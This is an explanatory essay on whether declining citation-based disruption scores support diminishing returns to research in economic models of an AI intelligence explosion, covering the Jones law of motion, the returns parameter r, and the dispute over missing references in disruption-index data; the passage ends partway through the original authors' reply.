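# Do citation measures of declining disruption support diminishing returns to research in AI takeoff models?

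## Returns to research in models of automated AI research

An AI takeoff model is a mathematical model of how fast artificial intelligence improves once AI systems do much or all of the research that produces better AI. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo any human at intellectual work could also design better machines than humans can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Current takeoff models mostly take their equations from growth economics, which had already studied how the number of researchers and the difficulty of finding new ideas determine how fast technology advances.

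AI companies have already automated a good deal of this research. According to figures from the developer Anthropic, cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Under full automation, AI systems would also choose the research questions, design and run the experiments, and train their own successors. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, and full automation would give them a far larger workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's, the computing power that OpenAI alone uses to run its models could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

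A workforce of that size would speed up AI research from its first day. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes this initial jump from what follows, when progress could keep getting faster or could fade. A software intelligence explosion is the case in which progress keeps accelerating through better algorithms and data alone, on a fixed stock of computing hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and calls the milder case "self-sustaining acceleration". Software gets most of the attention because a company can put an improved system back to work on research almost immediately, while better chips take years to manufacture.

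Better software speeds up research by supplying more research labour, but progress slows as the easy improvements run out. Growth economists describe the balance between these two effects with a parameter called the returns to research, written r.

### The law of motion

Most takeoff models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion and note that researchers have since applied it to particular technologies such as computer hardware and crops:

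(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the level of the technology. For AI it usually means software efficiency, or how little computation an algorithm needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so an algorithm that needs half the computation has twice the A. The term dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising, and dividing it by A gives a growth rate, such as 5% a year. E is the research effort at a given moment. The constant θ (theta) scales the whole expression, so it affects how fast progress happens but not whether it speeds up or slows down.

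The exponent β (beta) measures how strongly further improvement gets harder as the technology advances. If β is 1, the same team's growth rate halves each time A doubles; if β is 0.5, it falls by about 29%; if β is zero, improvement gets no harder. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this increasing difficulty the "fishing-out effect". In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples from AI: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Both were easy gains that can be made only once.

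The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace of progress rises when more research is done in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, a technology's growth rate falls as A rises. Jones argued that economies nevertheless kept growing steadily because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, had been growing exponentially, which offset the increasing difficulty of research.

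### What changes when AI supplies the effort

In Jones's setting, effort depends mainly on how many people there are. Automation ties effort to the technology itself. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the simplest version. Let A be the amount of human-equivalent research that a given quantity of computation yields, and let c be the fixed stock of computing power. If AI does all the research, then

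E = c · A

and doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research workforce. Putting this into the law of motion gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The last exponent determines whether progress accelerates or slows. As A rises, its growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal. Since β is positive, λ is larger than β exactly when r = λ/β is greater than one, which is the threshold at issue in the literature on software intelligence explosions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, borrows the words "foom" and "fizzle" for r above and below one.

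By the same algebra, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 87% as long as the last. If β is instead 0.9, r is 0.67 and each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates or slows, but how quickly it does so depends on β−λ. If λ and β were 0.3 and 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 93% as long as the last.

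Taken literally, an r above one means that A reaches infinity on a definite date, because the doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes this will happen. Real research proceeds in steps, since each new system has to be built and trained, and he shows that unless the length of those steps shrinks towards zero, growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. His paper uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which has the same threshold as the ratio λ/β but is a different quantity. r can also change over time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes a simulation in which r drops by a fixed amount each time software doubles, until it reaches zero at an assumed ceiling on how good software can get. It is therefore more useful to read "r is above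 one" as meaning that progress accelerates for as long as r stays above one.

The step from A to E depends on a substantial assumption, that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to A. This is close to exact if A measures how efficiently AI systems run, because doubling A then lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Much of the available data, though, concerns the efficiency of training. More efficient training yields more capable systems, not more of them, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption of proportional growth "potentially questionable". Tadepalli objects to measuring research on a single scale. Such a scale implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds that implausible. His own model keeps the law of motion, but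 an explosion requires both that the cost of running AI fall fast enough and that the share of research tasks only humans can do shrink fast enough. The equation above also omits compute bottlenecks, which arise because research needs experiments and the computing power for them is scarce.

### Reading r from past growth

Nobody can yet observe r under full automation, so modellers estimate it from the period when humans did the research. The simplest method relies on steady growth. If A grows at a constant rate, the left side of the law of motion is constant, and the right side must be constant too. But A^(−β) is shrinking at β times the growth rate of A, while E^λ is growing at λ times the growth rate of E. For the product to stay constant these must cancel, which gives

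r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

A technology that improves by 2% a year while the research effort spent on it grows by 4% a year has an r of 0.5. Davidson and colleagues prefer to describe r as the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning the total over the years. By this measure, 200 people working for a year contribute twice as much as 100 people working for a year, but doubling a laboratory's staff does not immediately double its technology.

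This shortcut is convenient because it needs only two growth rates, not separate values for λ and β, but it easily goes wrong. If a field expands for a decade and then stops hiring while its technology keeps improving, the growth rate of effort falls to zero and the ratio goes to infinity, although neither λ nor β has changed. Erdil and colleagues call dividing the growth rates the "naive method" and recommend it for rough estimates. They find that it can still work when effort rises without steady exponential growth, but that it may mislead when λ is small. Errors in measuring A and E also carry over into the estimate. If true research effort grew twice as fast as the head count used to measure it, the estimate of r would be twice the true value.

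### A toy example, counted in papers

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a whole-number example. In it, identical AI systems do all the research. They call these systems AGIs (artificial general intelligences), and each can do every task in software research. Each AGI writes one paper a month, and every paper counts as one unit of progress. The AGIs come to need less computing power but don't get smarter or faster, so when efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many.

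Both versions of the story start with one AGI, and the first doubling requires two papers and takes two months. In the slowdown, each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, so the first three require 2, 6 and 18. In the acceleration, each requires 1.5 times as many as the last. The table extends both series one doubling beyond the original example.

| Doubling | AGIs at work | Slowdown: papers needed | Slowdown: months | Acceleration: papers needed | Acceleration: months |
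|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

The workforce doubles at every row in both cases, so steps get longer only if the work required more than doubles. When the work triples, each step takes 50% longer than the one before. When it grows by half, each step takes 75% as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings would fit into eight months. If the number of papers exactly doubled each time, every step would take two months, which is the r = 1 case.

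In the law of motion, λ is 1 for this example because it ignores duplicated work. If the work required triples with each doubling, β is about 1.58 and r is about 0.63. If it grows by half, β is about 0.58 and r is about 1.7. Accelerating loops also occur outside AI. Davidson and colleagues point to the human population, which took roughly 1,100 years to go from 200 million to 400 million but only about 60 to go from 1.6 billion to 3.2 billion. More people grew more food and also found better ways to grow it.

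### Two claims that share the name "diminishing returns"

In the accelerating columns, each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so the average paper contributes a third less, in proportional terms, than a paper from the doubling before. Anyone who examined the papers one at a time would correctly find that each was yielding less. Progress still speeds up because the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

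"Diminishing returns" can mean that research productivity is falling or that r is below one. Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. Under the law of motion, it equals θ · A^(−β) · E^(λ−1), so it falls as A rises whenever β is above zero. If λ is below one, it also falls when a field takes on more people, even if the problems are no harder. For r to be below one, β has to be larger than λ, which is a much stronger requirement. When β is between zero and λ, research productivity falls but the loop still accelerates.

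Two technologies on opposite sides of the threshold can show the same historical decline in research productivity. If research effort grows by 4% a year in both, the first might improve by a constant 6% a year and the second by a constant 2%. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort, so it falls by about 4% a year in both. Yet r is 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Even a well-measured decline in research productivity therefore cannot show which side of the threshold a technology is on unless we also know the technology's growth rate.

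Chan and colleagues list the rising effort needed to sustain progress as the first of four frictions that work against an intelligence explosion, but they conclude, on what they describe as limited data, that diminishing returns would probably not prevent one. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, report a range of estimates of r for AI that runs from below 1 to above 1, which leaves room for doubt.

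People often cite two bodies of evidence from outside AI to support the pessimistic side. The first is a reported decline in the average disruption index, a citation score that is highest when later works cite a paper or patent without citing its references. The second is the economic measurement of research productivity, best known from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb.

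## How the disruption index is calculated and whether it tracks important work

Funk and Owen-Smith (2017) developed the disruption index for patents in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*. They wanted to know whether inventions from universities push existing technology aside or strengthen it. A citation count shows how often later inventors use a patent, but not whether they still use the older patents it cites, so Funk and Owen-Smith looked at what else the later inventors cited. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, applied the formula to scientific papers, and most research on disruptive science has used it since. The CD index, the D-index and DI1 are all names for this calculation.

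### From citations to a score

The calculation starts with a single paper or patent, known as the focal work, and the list of works it cites. The next step is to find every later work that cites the focal work, any of its references, or both. Each later work belongs to one of three groups:

- N_i is the number that cite the focal work but none of its references.
- N_j is the number that cite the focal work and at least one of its references.
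- N_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal work.

The score is

CD = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

This is an average in which each work in the first group counts as +1, each in the second as −1 and each in the third as 0. The score is 1 if every later work cites the focal work but none of its references, and −1 if every later work cites it together with its references.

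Suppose 10 later papers cite the focal paper but none of its references, 5 cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references, and 25 cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper. Then CD = (10 − 5)/(10 + 5 + 25) = 5/40 = 0.125, so the focal paper is mildly disruptive.

The reasoning is that if researchers cite a new work but not its sources, the new work has replaced those sources for their purposes. If they cite both, they presumably still need both. The formula is crude, however, because it ignores how many of the sources are cited. If the focal paper has thirty references, a later paper that cites it and one of those references lowers the score as much as a later paper that cites it and all thirty.

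Funk and Owen-Smith mostly counted citations from the first five years after a patent's issue, because annual citations of most patents peak within that time. Researchers call the resulting score CD5. A longer window can change the score. The patent on PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, scored 0.16 after five years but 0.37 by 2010, because inventors at first mostly cited its predecessors. In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) compared eight versions of the index on 10.7 million papers. On the standard version, more than 60% of papers also scored higher ten years after publication than five years after.

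If a work has no recorded references, N_j and N_k are both zero, so its score is 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Funk and Owen-Smith's list of celebrated inventions includes the patent on the polymerase chain reaction, the standard technique for copying DNA, with a score of 1.00. But that patent cites no earlier patents, so it could not have received any other score. The dispute over whether disruption has declined centres on works with no recorded references.

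### The third group and the variants of the index

N_k is usually by far the largest of the three numbers, and it depends on how widely cited the references are. Suppose the focal paper in the example had also cited a well-known methods paper, and that this raised N_k from 25 to 985 without changing the other two groups. The score would fall from 0.125 to 0.005, although nobody had used the focal paper any differently. A larger N_k moves the score closer to zero but cannot change its sign, which depends only on whether N_i is larger than N_j.

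One remedy is to leave N_k out:

(N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j) = (10 − 5) / (10 + 5) = 0.33

This variant counts only papers that cite the focal paper, so the score would be 0.33 whether 25 or 25,000 other papers cited the older work.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, show that the standard score equals the score without N_k, divided by 1 + N_k/(N_i + N_j). In the example that is 0.33 divided by 2.67, or 0.125 again. They also find that about 40% of the citations to a paper's references go to a single reference, so the standard score depends heavily on how the focal paper's citation count compares with that of its most-cited reference. Among 22 million papers with at least ten citations, the median paper had a reference with 119 times as many citations as the paper itself, which is why nearly all scores lie close to zero.

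*What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023) reviews several other variants that change what the formula counts. One of them, DI5, counts a paper in the second group only if it cites at least five of the focal paper's references. Funk and Owen-Smith also proposed mCD, which multiplies the score by the number of citations the focal work has received. The table applies these variants to the same example and assumes that two of the five papers in the second group meet the DI5 threshold.

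| Version | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard index (CD) | (10 − 5) / 40 | 0.125 |
| Without N_k | (10 − 5) / 15 | 0.33 |
| DI5 | (10 − 2) / 37 | 0.22 |
| mCD | 0.125 × 15 citations | 1.88 |

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) introduces a newer variant called 1D. It calculates a paper's score against each reference separately, as if that reference were the only one, and then averages the scores. Huang and Xie designed it to remove the penalty that the standard formula imposes on papers with long reference lists.

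### What a negative score means

James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA has a CD5 of 0.62. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper, which gave physicists and chemists a method for calculating the structure of electrons, has a CD5 of −0.22. Both papers report Nobel-winning work, and each received more than a hundred citations in its first five years.

The scores differ because one paper replaced earlier work and the other built on it. Watson and Crick's double helix replaced a rival three-stranded model, and biologists who accepted the new structure had little reason to keep citing the old one. Kohn and Sham built their method on established theorems, which remained relevant to the people who used it. A negative score means that more later papers cited the work together with its sources than without them, so it doesn't measure how large the advance was.

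Monsanto's patent on a soybean that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate is an even clearer case from the patent data. It scores −0.85 because all 150 patents that cited it by 2010 also cited at least one of its predecessors. The new seed made the earlier inventions more useful. Each predecessor received about 2.4 citations a year in the five years before the patent and about 15 a year in the five years after it.

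Funk and Owen-Smith never intended a low score as a criticism. They write that inventions which build on their predecessors account for "the lion's share of economic and social welfare returns" from technological progress, citing successive improvements in petrol refining. Across 2.9 million US patents, the correlation between the index and the number of citations was only 0.03. They presented this weak correlation as a strength because they wanted the index to measure the direction of an invention's effect separately from its size.

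In a takeoff model's law of motion, an improvement of a given size raises the technology level A by the same amount whether it replaces an earlier method or refines it. A field that progressed rapidly through refinements alone could still have a negative average disruption score.

The index can also miss cases where a new technology displaces an old one. Digital photography nearly eliminated film, yet Eastman Kodak's patent on an early digital camera scores just 0.06. Funk and Owen-Smith suggest this is because no single patent covered the arrival of digital photography. When a change comes through dozens of separate inventions, later inventors may have no single patent to cite in place of the old technology.

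### Tests against expert opinion and prizes

Researchers have tested whether the index can distinguish well-known papers that displaced earlier work from those that developed it, and whether it can pick important papers out of the whole literature. The evidence that it can do the first is considerably better.

Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars from a range of fields to name papers that had disrupted or developed their own discipline. The 104 papers nominated as disruptive had a mean score of 0.215, which is in the top 2% of all papers. The 86 nominated as developing had a mean of −0.011, which is in the bottom 13%. Lin and colleagues later analyzed the same survey and reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen disruptive paper has an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen developing one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to chance, and 1 is perfect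 separation.

The agreement is good, but 20 people is a small panel. Before asking for nominations, the interviewers gave each scholar a definition and an example of both kinds of paper, which may have steered their choices towards the kind of contrast the index detects. And since people nominate papers they remember, we can't tell from the survey how well the index works on the millions of papers that nobody would think to name.

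Nobel Prize papers offer weaker support for the second ability than their average score suggests. Wu and colleagues found that 877 of them had a mean score of 0.10, again in the top 2%, but individual scores vary widely. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) examined 511 Nobel papers and found that 107 of them, or 21%, had negative scores. One was the 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, made from sodium atoms a few months after another group had made one from rubidium. Compared with ordinary papers, Nobel papers were more than ten times as likely to be highly disruptive and three to six times as likely to be strongly developmental, but they rarely scored near zero. The score separated Nobel papers from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.78, which rose to 0.89 when Lin and colleagues ignored the minus signs.

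Distance from zero is thus a better sign of a major paper than a high score is, so averaging scores can hide major papers. A field with one paper at 0.5 and another at −0.5 has a mean of zero, the same as a field with two papers at zero.

Results for other prizes are worse. The table gives the AUC of the standard index in two studies that each compared honoured papers with a large background sample. Huang and Xie used 47 million papers from OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and Zhou and colleagues used papers from 1990 to 2020 in the Microsoft Academic Graph database. The last column shows how well a plain citation count did in Zhou and colleagues' study.

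| Honoured papers | CD, Huang and Xie | CD, Zhou and colleagues | Citation count, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Nobel Prize | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 0.55 | – | – |
| Physical Review Milestones (physics) | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

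The index does much worse than chance on the *Science* breakthroughs, which score lower than a randomly picked paper in about three comparisons out of four. The two studies' results also differ by around 0.2 or more on four of the five sets they share, even though both use the same formula. Their samples differ a good deal (Zhou and colleagues had only 63 Nobel papers, against 468 in the other study), but such large gaps suggest that the choice of database and period can determine whether the index appears to work.

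Zhou and colleagues set two main requirements. An index should identify recognised papers better than chance, and it should add at least 1% to the accuracy of citation counts alone. None of the eight versions met both. Dropping N_k raised the average AUC from 0.47 to 0.58, and DI5 reached 0.81, well below the 0.95 for citation counts.

1D did best of the eight on the first requirement, with an average of 0.88, and Huang and Xie report values between 0.94 and 0.98 for it. 1D may do well because it detects prominence rather than disruption. Lin and colleagues point out that it turns 106 of the 107 negative Nobel scores positive. The sodium condensate paper goes from −0.55 to +0.61 because 1D gives the paper's many minor references the same weight as the rubidium experiment it built on. Zhou and colleagues found that 1D also rates review articles, which summarise existing research, as more disruptive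 on average than original studies.

None of these prizes is awarded for disruption, which limits what the tests can prove. Zhou and colleagues compare their own benchmark to expecting a general school fitness test to identify future world champions. They add that honoured papers collect enormous numbers of citations, so it is very hard for another measure to identify them better than a citation count does. The low scores of the *Science* breakthroughs may be accurate, since an earlier classification of 335 such articles found that 77% addressed a known question and agreed with existing theory, while only 11% challenged the existing literature.

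*Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, 2026, *Quantitative Science Studies*) identifies groundbreaking work without relying on prizes. In a survey, researchers in Norway each rated a highly cited, a moderately cited and a little-cited paper of their own, including whether they considered it "groundbreaking". The final sample contained 1,214 papers by 459 researchers, who considered 27% of the papers groundbreaking.

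Leibel and colleagues then compared papers by the same author, so that differences in how generously researchers rate their own work would not distort the result. They also adjusted for discipline, year, type of contribution and number of references. Groundbreaking papers scored slightly lower on the standard index than the same authors' other papers, by 0.0026. The gap is small in absolute terms, but scores vary so little that it amounts to about a quarter of a standard deviation. The middle half of all the papers scored between −0.005 and 0. Among the 416 papers with the most complete citation data, the gap doubled to 0.0053. DI5 showed no reliable difference in either direction.

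Researchers are not neutral judges of their own papers, and the survey did not define "groundbreaking". Still, they mostly reserved the word for papers they also rated as both important and original, so they do not seem to have used it carelessly. Leibel and colleagues suggest that the index may measure disruption poorly, that researchers' ratings of their own papers may be a poor benchmark, or that the index may capture only the small share of groundbreaking papers that displace earlier work. Unless the ratings are at fault, the result is a reason not to treat a high score as a sign of importance. Earlier studies are inconclusive. Some found that scores rise with expert ratings of novelty, but one that inspected the highest-scoring papers in a single journal found that most were not landmarks.

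### Whether citations can show disruption at all

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index on more basic grounds. They were responding to a paper in *Science* that used the index to argue that researchers become less disruptive as they age. They mainly object that people cite for many reasons, including persuasion and habit, and that there is no accepted theory of why authors choose one reference over another. They use the term "bibliographic shift" for what happens when later authors cite a paper but not its sources. Calling that shift disruption requires a further assumption about what the citing authors meant by it.

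A blog post, *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), summarises a paper by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors that lists several other ways such a shift could come about. An author may give an old idea a new name, or leave out earlier work through carelessness or strategy. Others may cite a famous paper for show, or cite a review in place of the studies it covers. Newig and colleagues offer these as hypotheses and did not test them. The hypothesis about reviews does not seem to hold on average for the standard index, since Wu and colleagues found that review articles scored slightly below the original research they reviewed.

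Larrègue and Gingras give an example in which only three later papers exist. Two cite the focal paper alone and one cites it with its references, so the score is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. That is higher than the Bose–Einstein paper or Kohn and Sham's ever scored, though nobody would call such a paper a breakthrough. This is a fair objection to using the score to measure importance. It is a weaker objection to using the score for its original purpose of measuring direction, and an analyst can address it by excluding papers with few citations or by using mCD.

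Larrègue and Gingras's second illustration is harder to answer. They used the data behind the *Science* paper to rank countries by the share of their articles with a positive disruption score. Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) ranked highest. India had 34.3% and China 26.9%, although researchers in China had careers about as long, on average, as those in Iraq and Nigeria. The ten highest-ranked countries averaged about 1,800 publications each, and the ten lowest about 27,000. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the referencing habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or the replacement of internationally known references with local ones. They do not test these explanations against each other.

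The share of papers with positive scores is a crude measure, because a paper that scores barely above zero counts as much as Watson and Crick's. The ranking still shows that differences in how groups of authors cite can outweigh any difference in how innovative they are. Comparisons between decades carry the same risk, since citing habits also differed between 1950 and 2010.

The main defence of the index comes from a group around Lingfei Wu, who co-authored the 2019 study, both papers by Lin and colleagues, and the *Science* paper that Larrègue and Gingras criticise. In 2025, before that criticism appeared, Lin and colleagues proposed a narrower interpretation. They argue that the index measures relative innovation, in which a newer answer to a question replaces an older one, as light bulbs replaced candles. As evidence, they report that highly disruptive papers tend to share a subject with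 the reference they displaced. Among 49,077 papers with more than 100 citations and a score above 0.2, 52% were in the same field as their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4% expected by chance.

This makes it less likely that high scores are noise. But chance is easy to beat, because researchers mostly cite work from their own field, whether or not their own papers displace it. A comparison with low-scoring papers would be more informative.

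Lin and colleagues reject the common belief that the index measures absolute innovation, and they write in their 2026 paper that "development is no less important than disruption". If their narrower interpretation is right, a fall in the average score would mean that papers were displacing their best-known predecessors less often, which could happen whether research was speeding up or slowing down.

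## The reported decline in disruption and the dispute over missing references

The claim that research has become less disruptive comes mainly from a 2023 *Nature* study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk. Funk and Owen-Smith had introduced the disruption index it uses in 2017. INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, said in a 2026 statement that more than 300 media outlets reported the finding and that it reached congressional hearings and White House speeches. Critics argue that most of the decline comes from references missing from the databases. If they are right, little of the trend remains as evidence about the returns to research.

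### A steep fall in the average score

The main analysis covered 24.7 million research papers from 1945 to 2010 in Web of Science, a commercial citation database, and 3.9 million US patents granted from 1976 to 2010. Park, Leahey and Funk repeated the paper analysis on four other collections: PubMed, JSTOR, the American Physical Society's journals and a random sample of Microsoft Academic Graph. These added about 20 million papers, for a total of 45 million. They calculated the five-year score, CD5, for each paper or patent and averaged the scores by year.

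The average fell in every field. Among papers, the smallest percentage drop was in the social sciences, from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 (92%), and the largest was in the physical sciences, from 0.36 to zero (100%). Among patents, the drop between 1980 and 2010 ranged from 79% in computers and communications (0.30 to 0.06) to 92% in drugs and medical technology (0.38 to 0.03). An average of zero means that disruptive and developing papers roughly balance, so the 100% drop doesn't mean that physicists and chemists have stopped innovating.

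Most of the decline came early. Scores in the physical and life sciences fell only modestly after about 1980, and patent scores levelled off between 2000 and 2005. One of the journal's referees made this point in the *Peer Review File*. The same referee distrusted a sudden step in the life sciences around 1997 and suggested that Web of Science might have changed its coverage that year.

Park, Leahey and Funk tested several other explanations. The decline also appeared among Nobel-winning papers and among papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, so an increase in weak papers could not easily explain it. They also used regression, a statistical method, to estimate the effect of publication year while holding other factors constant. These factors were the field, the number of new works in that field and year, the average numbers of references and authors,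 and each work's own number of references. For papers, they also included the number of references to works outside the database. The effect of publication year was still negative and grew over time. They interpreted a comparison with randomly rewired citation networks as pointing the same way. They concluded that the decline reflected a real change in science and technology, which they attributed partly to researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier work.

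When another referee asked how the scores were distributed, the authors supplied the mean and median for selected years:

| Year | Papers: mean | Papers: median | Patents: mean | Patents: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 0.175 | 0.000 | – | – |
| 1960 | 0.111 | 0.000 | – | – |
| 1970 | 0.070 | 0.000 | – | – |
| 1980 | 0.065 | −0.001 | 0.388 | 0.240 |
| 1990 | 0.064 | −0.001 | 0.141 | 0.037 |
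| 2000 | 0.016 | −0.002 | 0.064 | 0.003 |
| 2010 | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0.051 | 0.000 |

The median paper scored about zero in each of these years, but the mean score for papers fell because high scores, always a minority, became rarer. The dispute is about where those high scores came from.

### How missing references produce a perfect score

Like the patent on the polymerase chain reaction, any work with no recorded references scores 1 once someone cites it, because only N_i is left in the formula. If nobody cites it, it has no score, because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

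The paper in the earlier example scored 0.125 because 10 later papers cited it but none of its references, 5 cited both, and 25 cited only the references. If the database lost the paper's reference list, all 15 papers that cite it would seem to cite it alone, and its score would rise to 1 even though neither the paper nor the way other researchers used it had changed.

A zero-reference record is a database entry that lists no references, whether or not the original document had any. Because most other scores are close to zero, a small share of these records can account for most of an average. Suppose that 10% of the papers in an early year are zero-reference records with at least one citation, which score 1, and that all the others score 0.03. The mean is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.127. If better record-keeping reduces that share to 2% in a later year, the mean is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.03 =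 0.049. The average has fallen by 61%, although papers with recorded references still score 0.03.

### The critics' reanalysis

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that something very similar happened in the real data. They began with the histograms that Park, Leahey and Funk had added when the referee asked about the distribution. A bug in version 0.11.2 of seaborn, the software library that drew them, dropped the largest values without warning, so the graphs omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1.

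The error affected only the plots. The yearly averages included all of these works, so it did not create the decline, but it hid how many works had the maximum score of 1. They made up 4.3% of the Web of Science papers with a score and 4.9% of the patents. The 4.3% alone add 0.043 to the average for papers, which was 0.040 over the whole period, so the other papers must have averaged slightly below zero. For patents, works scoring 1 add 0.049 to an average of 0.123, so the rest averaged about 0.08.

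When Holst and colleagues excluded every work that scored 1, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank substantially. This test is blunt because it also excludes papers that had references and scored 1. They couldn't be more selective with Web of Science because the original study's public data did not show which papers lacked references, so they repeated the analysis on 39.9 million papers in SciSciNet, an open database. About 8.9 million of these papers scored 1, and 97% of those had no recorded references. Among patents that scored 1, 78% had no recorded references. Removing only the records with zero references had much the same effect as removing every score of 1.

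The original regression had controlled for the number of references, but only as a straight-line effect. When Holst and colleagues fitted that model to SciSciNet, each extra reference lowered the predicted score by about 0.005, so a paper with no references should have scored about 0.05 higher than one with ten. The actual jump at zero is close to 1. They added a control variable that equals one for zero-reference records and zero for everything else, with these results:

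| Works | Fall by 2010, original controls | Fall by 2010, with the new control | Variation explained, original controls | Variation explained, with the new control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in SciSciNet, from 1944 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 15% | 95% |
| Patents, from 1980 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 10% | 52% |

The new control removed about three quarters of the decline for papers but only a little over half of the decline for patents. The last column shows that, in SciSciNet, whether the database lists any references for a paper explains nearly all the variation in disruption scores, including differences within a single year.

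A record with no references could still be accurate, since some documents cite nothing. To check this, Holst and colleagues randomly sampled 100 papers and 100 patents that had no recorded references and a disruption score of 1, then looked up the original documents. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Because the share of zero-reference records fell over time, they concluded that the published decline in disruption mostly reflects improvements in the databases.

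A referee had raised a related question before publication. Scores of exactly 1 were especially common among Nobel-winning papers before 1960, and the referee asked whether the structure of the citation data had changed. The authors answered that Web of Science was probably less complete and accurate for earlier periods, which was one reason they had started their main analysis in 1945. They added that the decline among Nobel papers continued after 1945.

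### The authors' reply

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, acknowledge the plotting fault but reject the conclusion. They ran the critics' regression, with its control for zero-reference records, on the original Web of Science and patent data. The predicted score of papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, and that of patents fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010. They also point out that Holst and colleagues' table shows a statistically significant decline for both papers and patents, which the critics had not discussed.

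Park and colleagues object mainly to SciSciNet. In that database, 23.1% of papers have a disruption score of 1, against 4.3% in Web of Science, and the share of records with no references is almost three times as high. Park and colleagues trace much of the excess to documents that are not research. The critics included news items, corrections, commentaries and book reviews, which rarely cite anything and which the 2023 study left out. Most of the *Nature* items that SciSciNet lists as journal papers, for example, are editorials, commentaries and other pieces that do not report research. The critics also included the humanities, which the 2023 study excluded. Humanities authors often cite in footnotes that databases record badly, and nearly 70% of SciSciNet's humanities records have no references.

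They also looked up the critics' sample of 100 papers in Web of Science and found 48. Web of Science had properly recorded references for 45 of these. The 2023 study had excluded the other three because two were not in English and one was not a research article. Among the papers in both databases, they found that 19.1% had references in Web of Science that were missing from SciSciNet, while only 1.2% had the reverse.

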